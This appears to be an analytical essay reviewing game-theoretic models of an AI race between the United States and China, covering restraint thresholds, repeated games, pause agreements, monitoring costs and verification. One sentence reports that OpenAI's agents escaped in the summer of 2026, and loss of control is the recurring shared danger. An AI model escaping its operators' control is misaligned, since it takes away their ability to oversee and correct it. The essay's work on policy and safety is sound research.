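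The race is a coordination game if the probability of disaster is above a threshold, which falls as the disaster gets worse relative to the benefit of victory. If the disaster is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50 per cent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. Many people who worry about AI would put the probability above 10 per cent and consider human extinction much more than nine times as bad as victory is good, so for them the race is not a prisoner's dilemma.

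But at the threshold, restraint only begins to be possible. With a disaster nine times as bad as victory is good, a state needs the following confidence in its rival:

| Risk of disaster, *p* | Chance of the rival's restraint needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 11% |

A government that put the risk at 12 per cent could rationally sign an agreement and still abandon it over modest doubts about the other side, so an agreement between two such governments would need very good verification.

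The severity of defeat does not affect the threshold, but fear of a rival's victory can still be an obstacle to an agreement, because the states need more trust when defeat would be worse. If defeat is five times as bad as victory is good, the required confidence at a 20 per cent risk rises from 44 to 71 per cent.

The threshold doesn't depend on how bad defeat is only because nobody wins if both sides hold back. In Abraham and colleagues' game, restraint means a slower race that one side still loses, so the difference between victory and defeat helps determine whether racing is worthwhile. An agreement to stop and an agreement to proceed carefully can therefore be different games, even if the danger is the same. A temporary halt would probably resemble the slower race, because both governments would be thinking about where they would stand when it ended.

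### What if the two sides see the danger differently?

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries make the same estimate of the danger, but acknowledge that real governments may not. In the example with a threshold of 1.6, suppose one government puts the shared cost at 1 and the other puts it at 5. The less worried government accelerates no matter what its rival does. The other expects this and accelerates too, although it considers the race a serious mistake. Both also accelerate if each puts the cost at 5 but believes the other puts it at 1.

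A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has a further reason to race. In Tan's model, a government might give its own system a 50 per cent chance of working safely and its rival's only 40 per cent. If *D* is 5, it will deploy a system with a value of 1 instead of requiring a value of 2. If *D* is 10, it will deploy a system worth nothing to stop its rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium and sees it in the public statements of several heads of American AI companies.

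A more frightening disaster then makes the race faster. Both governments can believe their own system is safer, though at least one must be wrong. A government that thinks its rival's system is safer will instead wait longer as the disaster gets worse. If it gave its rival's system a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its own 50 per cent, it would wait until the value reached 4 if *D* were 10, and 22 if *D* were 100. States could therefore weaken the saviour premium by giving each other convincing evidence of their precautions, even if they agreed on nothing else.

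Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a serious accident that falls short of catastrophe, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs. The other two models give more reason for hope. If an accident raised both governments' estimates of the shared cost from 1 to 4 in Abraham and colleagues' example, the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game, and a 40 per cent chance that the rival would show restraint would be enough to make restraint worthwhile. After a public accident, each government would also know that the other had seen the danger.

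The escapes of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 were a mild test of this. China and the United States agreed soon afterwards to set up their channel for AI incidents, but neither agreed to slow down.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments are coming to see loss of control as worse than they used to. They point to the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, the government safety institutes that followed, and President Biden's executive order of the same year. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and none of these measures required a government to give up any advantage over a rival. They show that governments take the danger seriously enough to study it, but not that governments consider it substantially worse than defeat, as the model requires.

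## Is the rivalry a single race or an endless series?

The prospect of meeting the same rival again may make restraint worthwhile even when the shared danger is too small to justify it in a single encounter. A state that breaks an agreement this year can expect the other side to retaliate next year. This threat fails if the first breach leaves the other side unable to retaliate, and some people expect AI to bring a victory that decisive.

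### How repetition can support restraint

Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the other gets 5. In a single game, neither has a reason to cooperate.

Now suppose they play round after round, and each round counts for δ times as much as the one before. Both follow a strategy called grim trigger, cooperating until the other player fails to and then never cooperating again. Lasting cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ). A breach brings 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore better if δ is above one half. A low δ can mean that the players are impatient or that they may not meet again.

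The general result is the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, almost any average payoff that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself can result from an equilibrium of the repeated game. Restraint is therefore possible in a long rivalry, but permanent racing is still an equilibrium.

Players also have to notice a breach. If it goes undetected for *k* rounds, the cheater collects 5 points per round, and cooperation is worthwhile only if δ to the power *k* is above one half. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is still worthwhile if detection takes six rounds, but not if it takes seven. Axelrod concluded that arms control agreements can be stable only if each side can detect violations soon enough.

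Grim trigger is harsher than necessary. Axelrod invited experts to submit programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and the winner was tit for tat, which conditionally safe teams follow in the evolutionary race models. It also won a second tournament, whose new entrants knew the first result. His best-known real case is the trenches of the First World War, where small units that faced each other for long periods often held their fire. Each side could have shelled the other's ration wagons, but would then have lost its own rations. Axelrod thought that arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union could develop similarly, without a treaty or much trust.

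If the players know which round is the last, cooperation breaks down. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both players cheat then. Since nothing they do in the second-last round can change that, they cheat in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In a 1985 article on relations between states, Axelrod and Robert Keohane listed four conditions that help the prospect of future dealings restrain states now: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about what others are doing, and quick feedback when others change course. A race with one enormous prize doesn't meet the condition of regular stakes.

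The record of real states is less encouraging than the theory. Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023) point out in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work* that states often interact repeatedly, yet they have gone through cycles of peace, arms races and open conflict, and have very rarely sustained a long disarmed peace.

Repetition may itself make an agreement harder to reach. Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but gives each side more reason to hold out for good terms. Terms better by 2 points a year are worth an extra 6 points over a three-year agreement and 60 over a thirty-year one. Washington and Beijing would presumably bargain hardest over a pacing agreement if they expected it to fix their relative positions for decades.

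### Why a terminal prize undoes it

A terminal prize ends the race when a player wins it. Suppose a breach in Axelrod's game has some chance of winning a prize that is worth 10 points a round forever and leaves the loser helpless. If the attempt fails, the usual punishment follows. Neither side can win the prize while both hold back.

At δ = 0.9, lasting restraint is worth 30 points, the prize is worth 100 and a failed breach is worth 14, so a breach is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 19 per cent. More patience barely raises this threshold, because it makes permanent dominance more valuable as well as restraint. The threshold is 22 per cent at δ = 0.99 and never rises above two in nine. In the ordinary repeated game, by contrast, enough patience always makes restraint possible.

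Conquest is also a prize that ends the rivalry, so this problem is older than AI. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They can agree to limit their arms, but only down to the level set by a "war constraint", because a state that disarmed further would tempt its rival to attack.

### A race that could end in any round

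Abraham and colleagues extend their one-shot game to a contest of this kind. In each round, each of two countries either holds back at the baseline pace or races at the accelerated pace. With probability *p*, nobody develops AGI in that round, and both collect interim returns from lesser advances in AI. Each gets *C* if both hold back and *D* if both race. If only one races, it gets *F* and the other gets *E*. With probability 1 − *p*, one of them develops AGI, both receive the payoffs of the one-shot game, and the contest ends.

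If each country had to fix its pace at the start, mutual restraint would be an equilibrium when

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

The left side is the net benefit of having raced when AGI arrives, weighted by the odds that it arrives in a given round. The right side is the interim return that a country gives up by racing alone.

If the countries can respond to each other, they can use a grim trigger. Restraint then requires

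(*A* + *B*)/2 + *pC*/(1 − *p*) > (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* + *pD*/(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

The left side is the value of lasting restraint. The first three terms on the right are the value of permanent racing, and the last two are the extra benefit of one round in which only the cheater races.

For an illustration, let *A* be 10, *B* 2, *x* 0.3 and *c* 1, and let the interim returns be *C* = 1, *D* = 0.8, *E* = 0.5 and *F* = 1.5:

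| Chance that a round passes without AGI, *p* | Average rounds until AGI | Value of restraint | Value of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 25.0 | 20.9 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 6.62 |

The interim returns that a breach would put at risk outweigh the benefit of cheating when AGI is probably far off, but hardly matter when it is probably close. Restraint and breach are equally good at a *p* of about 0.47, where AGI takes 1.9 rounds on average. Restraint depends entirely on the threat of punishment, since countries with a fixed pace would race at every *p*.

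A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice a breach and respond. If that takes a year, restraint in this example holds as long as AGI is at least about two years away. If it takes a month, restraint can hold until AGI is about two months away.

The model makes restraint easier to sustain by assuming that a country that races alone for a round improves its odds only in that round. In a real race, the country would probably carry its progress forward, so the punishment would come too late to undo its advantage.

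The result also depends on *C* being larger than *D*. If *D* were 1.2 instead of 0.8, restraint would fail at every value of *p*, because a threat to race forever deters nobody if both sides earn more by racing. The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has this structure, which game theorists call Deadlock, within each round. Two unsafe players earn 2 points each, while two safe players earn 1. The game becomes a dilemma only because the risk of losing everything builds up over the whole race. Without that risk, two unsafe players could expect 68 points each, compared with 59 for two safe players, so mutual safety is better once the maximum risk exceeds about 13 per cent.

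Abraham and colleagues hold *p* constant but acknowledge that AGI could become more likely as knowledge accumulates. Suppose both countries in the example above know that *p* will drop to 0.2 in five years and stay there. Both will race from then on whatever has happened before, so a breach in the fourth year can't be punished later. Both will therefore race in the fourth year too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier year, as in a repeated game whose last round is known. If the date were uncertain, this argument would be weaker but would still apply.

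A large shared danger can stop the unravelling. If *c* is 4 instead of 1, it exceeds the one-shot threshold of 1.6. Two countries that trust each other can then hold back even when AGI is certain to arrive in the current round, because the danger itself deters a breach that could not be punished later.

### When risks add up

In Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, repetition makes competition between the United States and China worse. The model starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation brings the most growth but both sides end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons" that come with AGI breakthroughs and the possibility of a preemptive strike also makes competition worse. The result on repetition is compatible with the folk theorem, which shows only that a long contest can support restraint.

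In Root's model, cooperation becomes possible when risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation accumulate. Suppose each round of racing carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. The cumulative risk is 18 per cent after ten rounds and 64 per cent after fifty. A single breach of cooperation adds only 2 points of risk, and the permanent race that follows as punishment adds the rest. Accumulating risk therefore makes the punishment much worse, but it does little to deter a state that expects to win before the punishment begins.

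### A race with no finish line

The model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* has no terminal prize. Two firms earn profits for as long as the contest lasts, and only a disaster can end it.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate *g* below full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, a chance per unit of time that a disaster ends their profits. The hazard stays the same or grows as the leader moves further above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety research catches up.

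A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which firms with equal capability advance together at rate *g* once they reach the threshold. If one firm is ahead under pacing, the laggard races to catch up while the leader decides whether and when to slow down and wait.

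Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the hazard:

| Hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Only pacing |

If the hazard rises as the leader gets further from safety, the table applies to the constant hazard that would make racing equally attractive.

Racing adds 1 − *g* to a firm's speed. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), and both are better off if the hazard is smaller than this. A firm that speeds up alone gains (1 − *g*)α. If the hazard exceeds this gain, a leader benefits from slowing down to the safety threshold for a while even if its rival never does, so permanent racing cannot be an equilibrium.

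Suppose α is 8 per cent a year, β is 4 per cent and *g* is one half. The cutoffs are then hazards of 2 and 4 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. If *g* rises to three quarters, the cutoffs fall to 1 and 2 per cent, and pacing is the only outcome left at a hazard of 3 per cent.

Faster safety research favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model because it shrinks the advantage of going faster than safety allows. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves at almost full speed, if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the leader's distance from safety. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, faster safety research could lead states to deploy more dangerous technology.

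In the middle zone, a small loss is enough to prevent restraint. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a slight lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival is certain to race throughout, slowing down would lower the leader's payoff by about 1.5 per cent, so the leader races too, even though both firms would do better under permanent pacing.

### When capabilities are hidden

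AI companies use their newest systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this by assuming that new capabilities stay hidden for a fixed period and bring neither profit nor danger until it ends. A firm that cheats keeps the lead it builds in that time, even if its rival then starts to race.

With α at 8 per cent, β at 4 per cent, *g* at one half and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, their formula gives the following limits, on the assumption that the hazard is constant above the threshold:

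| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 2.5% | 3.5 years |
| 3% | 8 years |
| 3.5% | 16 years |
| 4% or more | Any lag |

The lags are long because a few extra years of racing bring only a modest advantage at these growth rates. If α is 16 per cent and β is 12 per cent, a lead matters more, and the longest lag at a 3 per cent hazard falls from eight years to about two.

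Fudenberg and Koh suggest that external evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten the lag, which is the first step in Amodei's plan. States rarely let inspectors into their most sensitive projects, and a government that keeps a military system secret may never release it.

Quicker detection is not always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival is a "crazy" type that never stops. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below a threshold, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. If firms think a rational rival is more likely, both stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium alongside racing forever. If they think it more likely still, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

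At intermediate speeds, faster detection can do harm. Two firms that have agreed to stop at the same moment are each tempted to carry on until they see that the other has stopped, and faster detection strengthens the temptation by shortening the wait. In one example, the hazard is very high and each firm sees only an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. If the model's rates are yearly, stopping together is an equilibrium only when detection takes more than about 2.3 years on average. Once the average falls to about seven months, a firm is willing to stop first, because a rational rival will follow soon enough. Governments might have to improve monitoring a great deal before it helped.

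### What would change for states

Fudenberg and Koh only suggest that their results may fit the United States and China. For states, β would probably change most, since two armed forces may gain little by advancing in step. As β approaches α, the lower cutoff falls towards zero and the upper one does not change. If α is 8 per cent, raising β from 4 to 7 per cent widens the range in which both racing and pacing are equilibria from 2–4 per cent to 0.5–4 per cent.

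In this model, rivalry over relative position therefore makes pacing possible at lower levels of risk, because states gain so little from racing each other. But it also leaves them dependent on trust over a much wider range of risk levels.

How much a rival's progress hurts a government (β) can change with its circumstances. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explained states' concern about each other's gains by the constraints they face, without assuming that some states care more about rank. A government has more reason to fear a rival's progress if the rival could use it in an attack, so secure defences might lower β.

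Fudenberg and Koh note that if the two sides count the social losses from a disaster, as governments presumably would, pacing is easier to support and the range in which both always race is smaller.

The pacing strategy looks much harder for states to follow because it requires the leader to let the laggard catch up. A company that loses its lead loses some profit, but American supporters of pacing have so far promised to keep the lead over China, and Salib doubts that China would accept an agreement that froze that lead. The model also leaves out decisive victory and preventive war. If a lead could grow into permanent control, racing ahead of safety could bring a final victory as well as higher profits, and the threat to race in return would deter much less.

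### Is there a finish line?

Military AI has so far looked more like an endless series of races. Armed forces adopt it as many separate systems, for intelligence, targeting, drones, logistics and cyber operations, and a rival can copy or counter most of them. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, describe the threshold to AGI as unknown and perhaps unknowable. They expect increasingly capable AI to keep transforming armed forces and economies regardless of when companies cross that threshold. Even the atomic bomb, a single and obvious breakthrough, gave the United States a monopoly for only four years and did not end its rivalry with the Soviet Union.

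The argument for a single race is that AI could improve itself. If a small lead in AI research could grow within months into the strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, the loser might never get another round. Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power are a reason to think this outcome less likely, at least between the United States and China. Still, with the numbers used earlier for Axelrod's game, a chance of only about one in five of permanent dominance was enough to make restraint fail.

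American strategists disagree about whether to prepare for a single race or an endless series. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States avoid disaster during the transition and keep its long-term options open, whatever course AI takes. It explicitly does not offer a strategy for winning a race, and its advice makes most sense if the contest continues after AGI arrives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr worries about what happens if either country comes to think the other is on the verge of superintelligence. He proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

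A mistaken belief in a finish line can have the same effect as a real one. Suppose, in the example from Abraham and colleagues' game, one government thinks the chance of a round passing without AGI is 0.95 and the other thinks it is 0.2. The second would break an agreement that the first would keep. If the first government knows what the second believes, it will race too, even though it expects the rivalry to last many more rounds.

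## How much time does a state have if it slows down?

How long a leading state can slow its AI programme without losing its lead depends on how quickly its rival catches up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a leading and a lagging country month by month to work out how long the leader could pause alone, and how long both could pause under an agreement.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

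The laggard in Gan's model has two sources of progress. One is its own research, and the other is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches it from the leader. If *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and δ now stands for the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, the laggard advances at a speed of *a* + δ*G*. When the leader halts, the laggard has less and less left to learn from it, so diffusion fades as the gap closes. With *a* constant, catching up takes

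ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months.

Suppose the laggard is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Diffusion must then supply about 80 per cent of the laggard's progress at the start. The laggard closes the first half of the gap in less than four months but needs more than eight for the second half. By the end it is moving at a fifth of its original speed. In Gan's full model, where computing power grows and AI speeds up research, diffusion's initial share is 81 per cent.

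The six months and the 12 months are inputs to the model. Gan took them from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a research group. *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. The group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. Gan then calculated how much diffusion would make both figures true. The simple formula gives 94 per cent if the lead is four months instead of six, and 58 per cent if it is eight.

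Some evidence supports the estimate of the lead. Epoch AI, which tracks model capabilities, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Nobody has measured the catch-up time, because no leading state has ever stopped.

### Slowing down alone

Gan's model begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from the first point to the second. The monthly risk of catastrophe rises with capability and with the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. The laggard gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader does at full speed.

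A leader that pauses alone can wait 12 months before the laggard overtakes it. If it slows down instead, it can stay ahead indefinitely by progressing at least as fast as the laggard does through its own research, since diffusion stops once the two are level. In the model, this takes 0.86 per cent of the leader's computing power, against 50 per cent at full speed. A leader that uses 0.5 per cent loses its lead after about 20 months.

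Staying ahead does not make a slowdown safe, however. The table gives the probability of a catastrophe in either country under several American-style domestic policies, while the laggard races throughout:

| Leader's policy | If the first country to finish ends the danger | If the laggard also runs to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
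| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| AI research may use only older models | 87% | 97% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |

In the first column, the last two policies are worse than no slowdown. If the rival is ignored, they lower the risk from the leader's own programme from 75 per cent to 68 and 65 per cent. But they slow the leader mostly in the later stages, when AI is most capable and most dangerous, so the laggard almost catches up and develops equally powerful systems with less safety knowledge. Under the risk ceiling, the laggard's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. Fixed limits on research spread the delay more evenly.

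The AI Futures Project prefers a late slowdown, because the risk is highest then and the most capable AI can help with safety research. It would also relax the limit if China sped up, whereas Gan's ceiling would stay the same. Gan's result is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed ceiling than against one that adjusts to the rival.

The result also depends on the assumption, used in the first column, that whichever country finishes first removes the danger from both, perhaps by intervening to stop the other. Without that assumption, neither policy raises the global risk, but pausing alone achieves very little.

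A leader can gain time by slowing its rival. In the model, halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better security, adds 2.9 months to the time the rival needs to catch up. Halving the growth of the rival's research capacity, which restrictions on chips might do, adds 1.3 months.

### An agreement to pause

If both countries stop capability research, the gap between them stays the same and the pause can last longer. Gan calculates that a 24-month mutual pause with safety research would reduce the risk of catastrophe to 7 per cent if the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the laggard also finishes, the risk is still 79 per cent.

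Each country might cheat, so Gan adds a game about monitoring. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and if the laggard rejects it, the two countries race. If the laggard accepts, both pay for the monitoring and then choose, at the same time, whether to pause or to advance secretly. If one cheats and the inspectors find out soon enough, the other can restart its programme. The game covers one review of the agreement at a time and leaves out the effects of repeated play.

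In the main example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, and a race is worth 1. If one country cheats while its rival keeps pausing, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. Without monitoring, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

A country that cheats and is caught in time gets a payoff of only 1, because the race resumes. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time therefore makes cheating no better than compliance. At the start of the pause, the leader has 12 months to respond, so monitoring that takes 31 months on average to find a violation can still deter one. This monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, and each would accept a reduction of up to 1.5, the difference between its payoffs from a mutual pause and a race.

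But computing power keeps growing while capability is frozen. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later in the pause has more computing power and covers the same gap sooner. The other side has less time to respond, and monitoring has to be more intense to catch the cheat in time:

| Months into the pause | Laggard's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
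|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time is 6.9 months. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring, although the visible gap between them has not changed. Other assumptions move the date:

| Change to the example | Last month the agreement can hold |
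|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |

Matched safety research helps because it makes a mutual pause safer, and so more valuable, without making cheating more attractive. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a state that cheats to catch up before the scheduled restart.

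An agreement between more equal countries is harder to sustain. A laggard that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, and gains nothing from diffusion, catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so no agreement is possible at the original cost, although an agreement could at least begin at half that cost.

China may be closer to this case than Gan's main example suggests. In that example, the laggard does its own research at the speed that 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power would allow. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, which would give China about 11 per cent of the American amount. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so China's own research would run at about a third of the American pace. That pace falls between two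 of Gan's cases, in which the agreement lasts 2.5 and 8 months.

### How firm are the dates?

Gan presents the dates as illustrations, not forecasts. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 per cent risk at full speed come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan writes that the values he gives to survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. He also assumes the chances of catastrophe in the game (10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 if one advances and 40 if both do), which are lower than those in his simulation of the race.

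When Gan uses the simulated risks instead, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. At first, racing would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let its rival cheat than resume racing, so its threat to resume doesn't deter cheating until safety research has made racing less deadly. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the threat is believable from the beginning, but each side gains so little from pausing that the agreement fails almost immediately.

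Gan also assumes that a laggard gains a decisive advantage by passing the paused leader. In his simulation, a laggard that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause gets ahead, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first. Cheating helps the laggard only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance in a military confrontation.

The standard for deterrence is also lower than most governments would accept. It makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. By the same formula, a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheating country within 12 months would reduce each side's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what each side gains from the agreement.

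Growth in computing power is easier to check. Gan's assumption amounts to a fourfold increase each year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power has grown about 2.2-fold a year, but that figure seems to refer to dollar value, so computing power itself probably grew faster. If growth is slower than Gan assumes, the agreement would last longer.

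Governments could also limit that growth or make it reversible. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan wrote his paper partly to test, proposes a five-year pause between the United States and China. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, computing power built after the deal would be destroyed if the deal collapsed. Each country might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres, or the two might build them in third countries. These measures would remove much of the advantage of cheating late, unless the cheat had hidden the chips. Plan A would pause AI at the level of top human experts, which is much higher than the level at which Gan's example stops, so his dates do not apply to it directly.

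### When inspection is itself a threat

In Gan's game, the only drawback of monitoring is the resources it takes. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider that drawback negligible in most arms control and think the main obstacle is what inspectors learn. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. In their model, if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

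Their starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding weapons also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

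Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the 1980s, the United States dropped its demand for inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere" after realising that it could not accept them at home. The two sides agreed on narrower checks, including a sensor at one factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

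AI resembles aircraft more than battleships in this respect, because the same chips can serve civilian and military purposes. Inspectors might also learn how to build better models. In Gan's terms, such leaks would increase diffusion and shorten the leader's response time. The monitoring his agreement needs roughly doubles over the first 24 months, so if more monitoring means more intrusion, states could abandon the agreement to protect their secrets before they abandoned it over the expense. Kokotajlo's group estimates that verification hardware would initially cost less than $10 billion, which also suggests that money may not be the main constraint.

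Some of the danger depends on where countries build their AI data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping them apart from other data centres and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see less that is irrelevant to the agreement. An independent inspectorate could limit its reports to whether each side was complying, but both sides would have to trust it, and Iraq's experience gives them a reason not to. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI auditors whose memories can be wiped after an inspection. Each government would then need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the auditor.

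## Is a state a single decision-maker?

A government could sign a pacing agreement and intend to keep it while one of its own agencies secretly kept training an AI model. The race models described so far cannot represent this case because they treat a state as one player with one set of preferences, a simplification called the unitary-actor assumption.

Abraham and colleagues assume that countries guide their firms' choices, but acknowledge that states, firms and researchers are running overlapping races with different incentives. Roussel and colleagues list "nested games" among the limitations of their model. Their example is the United States, where the governing party must win a presidential election every four years and may prefer short-term policies that conflict with the country's long-term interests.

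### When the assumption is reasonable

Internal politics may matter little when the stakes are high and the chain of command is short. If a mistake could destroy the country, the president, the generals and the ministers would all suffer, so they have less reason to disagree. A short chain of command also means fewer people can delay or alter an order. Waltz makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with the political scientist Scott Sagan. He thinks deterrence requires only that leaders care about the damage a war would do to them, and a nuclear war would do so much damage that almost any leader would care.

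Sagan's answer, as The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes it, is that "imperfect humans inside imperfect organizations" control the weapons.

*Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1968) argues that the usual picture of a government as one rational person leaves out much of what happened even in the 1962 crisis, which should suit this unitary-actor assumption well. Allison chose the case partly because a small group had made the decision under extreme threat. President Kennedy told about 15 advisers to drop their other work, and they met as his representatives rather than as spokesmen for their departments. They considered six options, from doing nothing to invading Cuba, and settled on a naval blockade. Allison developed the argument in his book *Essence of Decision* (1971).

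### Orders and routines

Allison described a government as a loose alliance of large organisations. To coordinate thousands of people, an organisation trains them in standard procedures and prepares a limited number of plans. Leaders can choose among the plans, but they can rarely create a new one in time or supervise every detail. The best way to predict what a government will do next is therefore often to look at what its organisations are already doing.

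Soviet leaders wanted to keep their missiles in Cuba secret, but the construction crews laid out the sites just as they did at home, and American analysts recognised the patterns. American forces followed routines too. The Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles in California, then launched the tenth over the Pacific because it had scheduled the test before the crisis. According to Sagan, nobody had considered that the Soviet Union might mistake the launch for an attack. At a base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so they could launch them without authorisation, and somebody later altered the evidence to hide this from their superiors.

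The president and his advisers chose the blockade, but they did not control these risks or even know about them. So the unitary-actor assumption may work better for explaining a government's main decision than for estimating the chance of an accident, which models of races in which safety slows development try to calculate. In the racing-to-the-precipice model, if the winning government orders a safety level of 0.6 but its laboratories take only three quarters of the precautions, the risk of disaster rises from 40 to 55 per cent.

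Routines can also delay a dangerous technology. In 1956, General Curtis LeMay ranked the intercontinental missile sixth among the US Air Force's priorities, behind four new aircraft and a cruise missile. Navy leaders resisted submarine-launched missiles because they expected the money to come from their traditional programmes. Both projects needed pressure from civilians. Armed forces attached to their existing weapons might also be slow to adopt AI. But once an organisation has built an AI programme, it has jobs and budgets to protect, and Allison expected organisations to continue established programmes even after the costs exceeded the benefits. Routines are therefore more likely to slow a race at the beginning than to stop it later.

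### Organisations that protect themselves

An organisation may also sacrifice safety to its own interests. Sagan points out that senior officers have reason to blame accidents on equipment operators, because this protects the officers and costs less than changing a faulty procedure. The operators know this, so they have reason not to report incidents. Safety measures also compete for money with the weapons a service values most.

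If AI laboratories and military units behave in the same way, a government will underestimate the danger of its own systems and race in situations where it would have held back with an accurate estimate.

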